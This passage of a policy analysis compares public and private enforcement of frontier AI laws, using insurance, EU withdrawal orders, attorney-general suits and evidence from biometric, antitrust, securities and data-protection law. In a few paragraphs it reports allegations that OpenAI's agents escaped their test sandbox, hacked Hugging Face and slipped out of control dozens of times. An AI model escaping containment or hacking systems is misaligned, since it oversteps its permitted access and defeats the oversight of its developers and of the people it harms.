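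Near misses may also be rare. A model might behave well until it can do great damage, or an attacker's first successful use of it might cause a catastrophe. In either case, there would be no earlier, smaller accident to sue over.

Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require deliberate or reckless misconduct, but Weil's version would apply to risks a developer took without malice. The $10 billion award would also be ten times the compensation, just above the Supreme Court's usual limit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court prohibited punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and a developer would argue that punishment for a disaster that never happened is even less justified. A statute could change the rule on malice but not the constitutional limits.

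### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure against harm greater than their assets. If the developer with a one in a thousand chance of causing $200 billion in damage had to insure the whole amount, an insurer would need to charge at least $200 million to break even. If the insurer waived that charge for customers who installed the $50 million safeguard, the developer would save $150 million by installing it. The insurer would also have money to pay the victims.

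This works only if the insurer can tell which developers have installed the safeguard. Otherwise it charges everyone the same price, and an insured developer has even less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions and leaving part of each loss uninsured.

Trout favors a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks and leaves routine ones to the ordinary market. He wants it to encourage a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to demand precautions from them. The mandate would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since that would leave the risk within the same corporate group. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did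 not fund the research.

Some doubt that insurers would make developers safer. As Trout acknowledges, insurers in other markets have underpriced risks to win customers and accepted box-checking in place of real precautions. AI insurers would also have almost no history of catastrophes to base prices on. Insurers can still offer some cover without that history. In 1957, when the commercial nuclear industry had barely begun, American insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor. But that sum was tiny compared with the possible damage, and AI insurers might be just as cautious.

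Legislators may also offer a cap on liability in return, as they did for the nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that this pays victims quickly but leaves a gap between the compensation available and the damage an accident could do. Today the American system provides about $16 billion, much of it from payments that every reactor operator must make after a serious accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. A similar cap for AI would protect developers from very large losses by law, just as judgment-proof companies are protected in practice.

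Insurance cannot replace liability. California's working group on frontier models suggested in its draft report that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that insurance probably would not work without liability. A developer that owes its victims nothing has no loss to insure. Insurance could also conflict with Weil's proposal, because California does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. The state legislature would have to change that rule before an insurer could price the risk of a $10 billion award.

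### Orders to change or withdraw a model

A fine leaves a dangerous model on the market unless the developer chooses to change or withdraw it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also request that a developer change a model or remove it from the market. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. It can then make these commitments binding and close the matter.

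Article 93 sets different conditions for different measures. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. That clause does not mention Article 55, which covers systemic risks. The Commission can request specific safeguards against systemic risks only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires the measure to be necessary and appropriate, but does not require an evaluation. Cornelißen calls recall the Act's most severe remedy, and the Commission's spokesman said it was for "extreme cases".

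Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the developer with $30 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, it sells about $16 million a day there. Withdrawing for 55 days would cost it about $900 million in revenue, as much as the maximum fine. It would lose less in profit, since it would save the cost of running the model for those customers.

For the same reason, a developer might prefer to disobey a withdrawal request and pay the fine, which is capped at the same 3 percent. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing, but Article 101 does not explicitly provide for this. The article does mention a "periodic penalty payment", the usual way to pressure a company that refuses to obey, but it does not set an amount or specify when the Commission may impose one. Under competition law, such payments can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover,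 which would be about $4 million a day for this developer.

The penalty clauses in the three American frontier laws authorize only monetary penalties. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, but the 2026 amendments removed that power. The attorneys general of California and New York can still seek injunctions against unlawful business practices under older statutes, so a court might order a developer to carry out a test it had promised. A court would be less likely to order a developer to withdraw a model, because none of the frontier laws prohibits releasing a dangerous one.

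A private claimant can also seek an injunction, but someone already injured usually wants compensation more than an order about future conduct.

An order to withdraw a model cannot recall every copy once the developer has published the weights, because users can run the model on their own computers. Withdrawal also hurts customers who rely on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages. If the developer can fix the fault, requiring a specific safeguard would often be the better remedy. Withdrawal makes more sense when nobody yet knows how to fix it.

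### Who receives the money

Victims receive no share of the fines or civil penalties under these laws. The Commission's fines go to the EU budget, and the Illinois General Assembly directed the state's penalties to a fund controlled by the attorney general. If OpenAI had to pay $900 million over the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim for the cost of the intrusion.

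A large penalty can leave less money for victims if the developer is close to bankruptcy. American law gives victims some protection when a company is liquidated, by ranking most compensation claims ahead of fines and punitive damages. But it does not require a regulator to return a fine the company paid years earlier.

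## Which cases get brought

A sanction deters a developer only if someone is likely to bring the case. When choosing cases, a regulator has a fixed budget and answers to political superiors, while a law firm considers its likely share of the winnings. Regulators and private parties therefore tend to leave different breaches unpunished.

### What holds a regulator back

A regulator's budget seldom grows when companies break more rules, so each new investigation takes staff away from another. Cases against frontier developers are especially expensive because the regulator needs engineers who can test a model as well as lawyers who can defend the results in court for years.

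The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and in 2025 the office had more than 125. Many of these staff do not work on enforcement, since the office also funds research and promotes AI use in European industry. An engineer who can test a frontier model can earn several times an EU salary at the companies the office investigates. The Commission has responded partly by buying in expertise. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

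If the AI Office ignores a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, no other public authority can act. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, such as hiring software. Member states had to name these authorities, and a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing. The delay matters more for hiring software than for frontier models, because the AI Office enforces the duties on those models.

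Governments can also tell an agency to stop enforcing. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, ordered its staff to suspend investigations and most other work. That December, after the White House asked agencies to remove burdens on AI, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had told the start-up Rytr to stop offering a tool that could write fake customer reviews. Yet less than a year later the FTC was demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so priorities can change in either direction.

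The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. There is no public evidence that this pressure has stopped a case under the AI Act, but the commissioners who would approve a fine have to consider trade with the United States as well as the developer's conduct.

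A regulator may also grow too close to the companies it supervises, because it depends on them for information and its staff may hope to work for them. In AI policy, few people have the necessary expertise, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, lists its contributors' new employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind the law, has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the California agency that receives incident reports. None of these moves proves bias, and the move to the state agency gives California expertise it needs.

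### What attorneys general have done about AI

State attorneys general have brought far more AI cases than the Commission, mostly under laws that predate the technology. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes their use of consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing statutes. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest after alleging that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children.

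Florida followed on 1 June with a suit against OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

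Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which probably favors cases the public can easily understand. Harm to a child is easier to explain than a missing risk assessment. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

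MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in August that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the Hugging Face hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further.

In September 2025, after talking with Altman about chatbots and children, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, as Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. A year later he opened a formal investigation into the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November 2026.

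His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is true, a subpoena is weaker in practice than in law, at least until a judge enforces it.

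OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The reply does not answer the allegations, but it does point to a drawback of leaving enforcement to officials with limited staff, who have to pick a target and whose choice may leave its competitors untouched.

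### Whether California has used SB 53

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Bonta bases his complaint on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, although the Unfair Competition Law would let him rely on a breach of another statute.

One reason for using older law is that SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the hack. State officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

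The older laws also allow an injunction. Their penalties could be small. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents would cost OpenAI only $200,000, unless the court counted each customer who saw a misleading safety claim as a separate violation.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported the company's denial. OpenAI argued that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53. If California's one-year limit on suits for penalties applies, the attorney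 general has until February 2027 to sue.

It is hard to know how many other breaches there have been. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law includes no systematic check on compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of the law supports it on this point. Ziosi and colleagues, who are more favorable to SB 53, also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers' disclosures are not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymized totals.

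California's lawyers must also defend AI laws before they can enforce them. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a suit that Elon Musk's xAI filed days before a law on disclosing training data took effect.

### What a private enforcer gains by suing

Paying people to enforce the law can produce too many cases. William Landes and Richard Posner explained why in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), which builds on Becker's model of deterrence.

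If a breach causes $1 million of harm, a state can make companies expect to pay that much by catching one offender in ten and fining it $10 million, which requires few investigators. If the state instead gives the $10 million to whoever proves the breach, the reward attracts more investigators, who might catch half of all offenders. Companies would then expect to pay $5 million for the same $1 million of harm, and some would overspend on compliance or withdraw useful products. The state could cut the reward, but that would also drive investigators away, so it can no longer choose the size of the sanction and the chance of detection separately.

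Landes and Posner also saw value in a public enforcer's freedom not to bring a case. A rule written in general terms will sometimes forbid harmless conduct. An official can ignore those violations, but a private enforcer who stands to collect $10 million has no reason to.

Private enforcement can produce too few cases as well. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that private enforcers act only if they expect the reward to cover their costs, while a state may have good reason to spend more on a case than it collects. If private parties could earn $1 million for proving that a developer had skipped a safety test, the reward might not cover the expert work, and someone outside the company would first have to discover the omission.

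Steven Shavell extended the point to ordinary lawsuits in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997). A claimant compares the likely award with their own legal costs. They ignore the costs to the defendant and the court, which leads to too many suits, but they also ignore the benefit to others when companies become more careful, which leads to too few.

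Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs a user $50,000, and no affordable safeguard would have prevented it. Suing costs $20,000, so the user sues and gains $30,000. The defendant and the court spend another $30,000, and nobody becomes safer. Now suppose a different fault costs each of 1,000 users $5,000, and a $100,000 safeguard would have prevented it. No individual will spend $20,000 to recover $5,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would save its users $5 million.

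Statutory damages and class actions make it more worthwhile to sue when a breach harms many people but each person's loss is small. They can also encourage suits over breaches that did little harm overall.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois has tested private enforcement on a large scale. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before collecting someone's fingerprint or face scan, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get written consent. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately, or their actual loss if that is greater.

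In 2014 the theme park company Six Flags took a thumbprint from 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach for a season pass without written consent. His mother sued, without alleging that anyone had misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that the violation of his statutory right was enough of an injury for him to sue. It reasoned that the legislature had relied on private suits to make companies comply before anyone was harmed.

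The number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after it and more than 200 the year after that. These figures come from a study by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Goldberg and Hansen use them in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (2025) to argue against private enforcement of AI laws.

The sums at stake also grew. White Castle, a restaurant chain, had its workers scan their fingerprints to use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held by four votes to three that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers $17 billion, which amounts to about 1,800 scans per worker at $1,000 each. Counting each worker only once would have made the total $9.5 million.

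The court noted that judges could award less and suggested that legislators reconsider the law. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, close to the per-person figure. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly scans them in the same way. The legislature took five years after *Rosenbach* to correct the law's worst feature, but it did so without abolishing private suits.

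Critics focus more on the settlements than on whether companies changed their behavior. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a suit over software that recognized faces in users' photos. That November it switched the software off worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. Regulators elsewhere were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit was not the only reason. In a 2022 settlement with civil liberties groups, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States. Other companies withdrew features from Illinois. Google's Nest doorbells, for example, do not recognize familiar faces there. These examples show that the law changed some products, but nobody seems to have measured how many employers obtained consent before and after 2019.

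Goldberg and Hansen report average payouts of $506 per claimant and $11.5 million to lawyers for representing a whole class, so comparing the two figures directly is misleading. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund, while about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each.

Texas offers a useful comparison because it regulates the same conduct but lets only its attorney general sue.

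| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any person aggrieved | Attorney general |
| Sum per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, to the claimant | Up to $25,000, to the state |
| Suit against Facebook (now Meta) | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Settlement per resident of the state | About $50 | About $47 |

Private claimants sued Facebook seven years before Texas did, and Texas filed only after the company had announced that it would switch the software off. By then the Texas law had been in force for more than a decade without a case. Texas avoided the many suits against small employers, but until 2022 a company there had little reason to fear the law.

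### Unsolicited calls and texts

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets Americans claim $500 for each unlawful call or text, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. According to Goldberg and Hansen, claimants filed 2,788 suits in 2024, 67 percent more than in 2023. In the first quarter of 2025, they filed 507 class actions, more than twice as many as in the same quarter of 2024. Some suits were over marketing texts that arrived before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., including texts from shops whose customers had signed up for messages.

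The totals can also be very large here. A federal court ordered the marketing company ViSalus to pay $925 million for about 1.85 million calls. In 2022, an appeals court upheld liability but told the trial judge to consider whether a sum that large was constitutional.

Despite all this litigation, Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, as estimated by YouMail, which sells call-blocking software. Private lawyers prefer defendants they can find and who can pay, such as retailers, while many fraudsters operate from abroad under false numbers. Regulators have also struggled with these callers. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

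Like the retailers, frontier developers are easy for claimants to find, and the largest can pay. The people who misuse their models are often as hard to reach as the fraudsters.

### The case against private suits over AI

Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen wrote their paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank in Washington. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies against product liability claims. Their clients would benefit from fewer suits, but the paper's arguments still deserve to be judged on their merits.

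They mainly argue that penalties need a prosecutor's judgment. An AI error may come from the developer, the company using the model or the user, and an official can investigate before deciding whether anyone deserves punishment. They cite Bonta's 2021 statement that three in four companies fixed their breaches of California's privacy law after his office notified them. This supports Landes and Posner's case for discretion. But a developer that skipped a test before release cannot fix the breach the way a company can correct a faulty privacy notice, because users have already been exposed to the untested model.

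Goldberg and Hansen's second argument is that private plaintiffs pursue technical violations. The Illinois and robocall cases largely support this where a statute lets people collect money without having been harmed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, lawyers similarly used California's consumer laws to sue nail salons for using the same bottle of polish on several customers. Voters responded in 2004 by requiring claimants to have lost money or property.

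That history supports an injury requirement more than a ban. Goldberg and Hansen accept suits for compensation under existing law but say that no new ones are needed and that AI bills with a private right of action have failed. The latter claim is out of date, because Newsom signed SB 243, a chatbot law with a private right of action, in October 2025. That law also contains the injury requirement whose absence they criticize elsewhere.

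They describe government enforcement as generally less speculative, but their complaint about multiplying a fixed sum by thousands of violations applies to government suits too. Florida's suit against OpenAI asks for $10,000 per violation, twice the highest fixed sum in the Illinois law.

### The case for private suits

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards and colleagues want private suits alongside better-funded regulators. Hartzog and Richards are law professors who have long argued for stronger privacy law, and one co-author works for the Future of Privacy Forum. The paper relies on research by the legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, who argues that private suits bring in money and information the state lacks, and give people public recognition that someone wronged them.

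The argument about money is strong in Europe, where the AI Office is small and supervises every developer of general-purpose models. The argument about information holds for failures that users can see in their own chat logs, as in the Raine case, but not for a developer's failure to test a model for biological weapons risks.

Another argument for private suits is that a president or governor cannot order claimants to drop their cases. The events at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the FTC show that regulators do face the risk of being ordered to stop. But a legislature can block private suits by abolishing the claims or overriding the state law behind them.

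The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that depends partly on donations, supports a New Jersey bill with statutory damages of $5,000 per violation by a chatbot provider. According to an article quoted in EPIC's *Gadget Review* (2026), the group believes that providers have put profit before users' safety and should not regulate themselves. That is a good reason to have an enforcer, but it does not establish who the enforcer should be. A critic in the same article warns of outsized exposure to litigation. If a court found one violation for each of 100,000 users, the provider would owe $500 million, so New Jersey would do well to define a violation more carefully than Illinois did. In early November 2026, the bill was awaiting a committee vote.

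Some private claimants do not sue for money. That month four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies are building systems they cannot understand or reliably control, and asks only for an injunction. The lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January. His firm had already sued OpenAI in April for a client who blames ChatGPT for severe mental illness, according to Redmond's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026).

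Landes and Posner's model does not describe the nonprofits well, since they have no reward to gain by suing. They also sued five developers at once, while Bonta chose one. In their complaint, they say the companies "must be stopped". An elected official who made such a broad demand would have to answer to voters for it. A judge who agreed with the groups would still have to decide what the companies must do differently, and SB 53 contains no safety standard to apply.

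## What other fields of law show

The frontier AI laws are too new to show which kind of enforcement makes developers comply. Competition, securities, data protection and environmental law all use both public and private enforcement, and researchers have tried to compare the results. These comparisons are all difficult because courts and agencies record what offenders paid, but there is no record of the breaches that companies decided not to commit.

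### Forty American antitrust cases

Since 1890, American law has let victims of cartels and monopolies sue for three times their losses, while the Justice Department prosecutes cartels as crimes. In most years, private parties file more than nine in ten federal antitrust cases.

Lande and Davis's *Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2008) examined 40 large private cases that had ended since 1990. The claimants recovered between $18.0 billion and $19.6 billion in cash. Over the same period, the Justice Department's criminal antitrust fines came to $4.2 billion, and courts sentenced offenders to about 429 years of prison or house arrest. Lande and Davis valued each year at $5 million, a figure they thought too high, which brought the department's total to $6.4 billion. They concluded that private suits probably deter more than criminal prosecutions do.

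This conclusion depends heavily on which cases one counts. Only 14 of the 40 private cases concerned violations that had also led to criminal penalties, and Lande and Davis accept that these may be the fairer comparison. However, they compare the 14 cases with fines alone, and adding the prison sentences removes most of the difference.

| Private cases counted | Private recoveries | Criminal fines | Fines plus prison at $5 million a year |
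|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | $18.0–19.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| The 14 that also led to criminal penalties | $6.2–7.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.4 billion |

Lande and Davis (2011), in *Comparative Deterrence from Private Enforcement and Criminal Enforcement*, tried to better justify the dollar value placed on prison time. They looked at the values that regulators place on a year of life, payments to families of the September 11 victims, awards for wrongful imprisonment and two earlier estimates by economists. They valued a year in prison at $2 million and a year of house arrest at $1 million. They then tripled every penalty on individuals because a person may fear a sanction more than a company does, though they call the tripling arbitrary. With these weights, the department's fines, restitution and sentences total about $6.8 billion. For the total to match $18 billion,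 a year in prison would have to deter as much as a fine of roughly $36 million.

Their finding about who discovered the violations matters more for AI. Fifteen of the 40 cases followed no government action, and they produced 43 to 47 percent of the money. That suggests private lawyers find violations that officials miss. But one case, against vitamin makers, accounts for more than half of that money. If officials had found the vitamins cartel first, the share would have been about a fifth. Lande and Davis acknowledge that they could not always tell who came first, because government investigations are confidential.

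A more basic weakness of the sample is that Lande and Davis looked for large successes and left out suits that failed or recovered less than about $50 million. Their figures therefore cannot show how often private suits succeed or what the unsuccessful ones cost. Nearly all the cases settled, perhaps partly because defendants wanted to avoid a trial. Both also hold positions at the American Antitrust Institute, which supports private enforcement and funded the research.

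### Whether money paid measures deterrence

Three Justice Department officials, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), argue for prison sentences in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, a defense of their own program. They calculated that fines alone would need to equal about twice a year's sales in the affected market to deter a typical cartel, one that expects to raise prices by 10 percent for six years. Many companies could not pay that much. The officials also argue that an employer can reimburse an executive's fine through a bonus or a pay rise. They cite a senior executive who told a former head of the antitrust division that once his liberty was at stake, "there is nothing that the company can do for me".

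Prison also helps officials find cartels, because an executive who fears it has a strong reason to confess before a colleague does. A dollar comparison leaves out this benefit because it counts only deterrence, not the cases that the threat of prison helps uncover.

Lande and Davis respond that executives keep forming cartels, so they do not treat prison as infinitely bad. Between 1990 and 2007, courts sentenced 550 people in the antitrust division's cases. This fairly answers the claim that no sum of money compares with prison, but it does not establish what sum is equivalent. The law professor Daniel Crane adds that damages often arrive many years after a cartel begins, when the managers who formed it may have left. The prospect of paying damages may therefore have little influence on the people who decide whether to form a cartel.

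Wouter Wils, a European Commission official, argued for public enforcement on broader grounds. In *Should Private Antitrust Enforcement Be Encouraged in Europe?* (2003), he called it "inherently superior" for preventing violations. He reasoned that public authorities have stronger powers to investigate and punish, that private claimants pursue profit, which often differs from the public interest, and that lawsuits are expensive. Private damages claims were rare in Europe when he wrote, so his argument was theoretical. His point about investigative powers is also weaker where claimants have American-style discovery.

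The antitrust results apply best to AI harms with a paying customer or another obvious victim. Buyers from a cartel have invoices, and an economist can estimate their loss by comparing prices before, during and after the cartel. The harm builds up over years, and buyers may become suspicious when every supplier raises its prices at once. Similarly, a company that an AI agent has hacked knows that it is a victim and can add up its costs. But when a developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, nobody has a loss to measure at that point. If the model later contributes to an attack, the harm will probably be sudden, and its cause will be harder to prove than an overcharge.

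For now, the European and American frontier AI laws do not provide for prison. Their penalty clauses punish the developer, not the manager who approved a release. If Werden and his colleagues are right about executives, this is a weakness in both fines and damages as they stand.

### Securities law in 49 countries

Securities law, like the frontier AI laws, relies heavily on making companies publish the truth about their risks. A company that sells shares to the public must issue a prospectus. Investors can sue if it is misleading, and in most countries a regulator can also investigate.

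La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules in force in December 2000. They turned the answers into three scores between 0 and 1, for the disclosure a country required, how easily investors could recover losses, and the formal powers of its public enforcers. On the second score, for example, a country got 1 if investors only had to prove that a prospectus was misleading, and 0 if they had to prove intent or gross negligence. They then compared the scores with seven measures of stock market development, allowing for each country's wealth, court efficiency and shareholder protection.

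Higher disclosure scores were associated with more developed markets on all seven measures. An increase in the disclosure score equal to the gap between the Netherlands and the United States was associated with 52 percent more listed companies per person, and an increase in the liability score equal to the gap between Denmark and the United States was associated with 28 percent more. The public enforcement score was related to only two of the seven measures. When the economists analyzed all three scores together, disclosure was still related to every measure and liability to three, but public enforcement was related to none.

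The World Bank took up the conclusion that private enforcement does more for financial markets, but the paper reports an exception in the richer half of the countries, where greater public powers went with larger markets, mainly because of the regulator's power to make rules. This exception is the finding most relevant to the EU and California, which are both rich. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002), in a draft with the same title, had concluded that public enforcement benefits markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. A result that changes this much between drafts is a weak basis for choosing one route over the other.

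### Budgets instead of powers

A regulator with wide powers but no staff can do very little. Jackson and Roe's *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) therefore replaced the score for formal powers with two measures of resources: the regulator's staff per million people and its budget relative to the size of the economy. The main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

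Some countries rank very differently under the two approaches. France scored 0.77 for formal powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget, relative to the size of the economy, was only about a third of the average. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight.

Regulators' resources predicted market size much better than their formal powers did. In calculations modeled on those of La Porta and his colleagues, resources had a statistically significant link with market size in 14 of 16 tests, compared with 3 of 12 for formal powers. When Jackson and Roe added the private enforcement scores, staffing remained significant in 19 of 20 tests. Disclosure often remained significant too, but liability rules rarely did and were sometimes associated with smaller markets. La Porta and his colleagues had also counted regulators' employees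 and found no effect, but they used the total number rather than staff relative to population, which makes a large country's regulator look well resourced even when it has few staff for the country's size.

Neither study shows that enforcement caused markets to grow. A country with many shareholders may demand a better-funded regulator, and Jackson and Roe think causation probably runs both ways. Their results also weaken when they limit the influence of a few unusual countries. Staff numbers are a rough measure of enforcement, since a securities regulator also writes rules and monitors trading, and the study cannot separate the effects of these tasks.

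Later research has dealt with some of this. Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang write in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that studies with better data and methods have established that enforcement affects markets, not just the reverse. Several of these studies examine cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator. Jackson is defending his own earlier finding, and evidence that SEC cases have an effect does not prove that they have more effect than private suits.

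*The road not taken* compares the two routes more directly, using SEC accounting cases and class actions by investors. The class actions produced larger settlements, but the SEC's cases involved larger and longer misreporting. Chief executives' tenure also fell more sharply around SEC sanctions than around class actions. The SEC seems to have picked the more serious misconduct, which is another reason not to judge either route by the sums paid.

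The most useful lesson for AI is to look at a regulator's resources before its powers. But comparing regulators by staff per million people would be misleading, because a securities regulator may supervise thousands of companies and the AI Office only a few dozen.

The results on private liability are harder to apply to AI. A misled investor can point to a purchase and a fall in the share price, and thousands of others may have the same loss, whereas a person who reads a misleading safety framework usually loses nothing. Securities cases are also easier to prove, since a court can compare the prospectus with the accounts and nobody has to test a model. Jackson and Roe note that securities suits often just move money from one group of innocent shareholders to another. This common objection does not apply when an AI developer compensates an injured user or a hacked company, because the money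 goes to someone outside the developer.

### Fines and damages for data protection breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows both fines and private lawsuits, so the two can be compared directly under one statute. National authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, including for distress.

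Fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are large but uncommon. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines between May 2018 and January 2025. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €3.5 billion of that. The advocacy group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only about 1.3 percent of the data protection authorities' cases ended in a fine. noyb files many complaints itself, so it has an interest in showing that fines are rare. Authorities can also end a case with an order or a warning instead of a fine.

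Damages claims developed more slowly, because courts first had to decide what counts as damage. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), a man sued the Austrian postal service for €1,000 after it used an algorithm to infer which political party he favored. It had not shared the result, but the inference upset him. The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that to receive compensation, a claimant must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them, but the damage does not have to be serious.

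Later rulings made the claimant's task easier in some ways:

- **Fear can be damage.** After hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21) that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. The agency also had to prove that its security had been appropriate.
- **A purely hypothetical risk is not damage.** In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), shop staff gave one customer's documents to another and got them back within about half an hour. The Court held that the customer could not claim for a fear of misuse if nobody had actually seen the data.
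- **Damages only compensate.** In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21), the Court held that Article 82 does not serve to punish, so a court may not increase an award because the breach was serious.

Private lawsuits over a leak of Facebook data could cost its owner, Meta, more than the regulator's fine did. In April 2021, someone published phone numbers and other details that outsiders had collected on about 533 million users through Facebook's contact search. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million in November 2022. Two years later, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data is itself damage and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. If all six million or so Germans affected collected that sum, Meta would owe €600 million in one country, more than twice the fine for the whole EU. The total depends on whether consumer groups can combine such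 small claims. A German consumer association began a collective action in late 2024.

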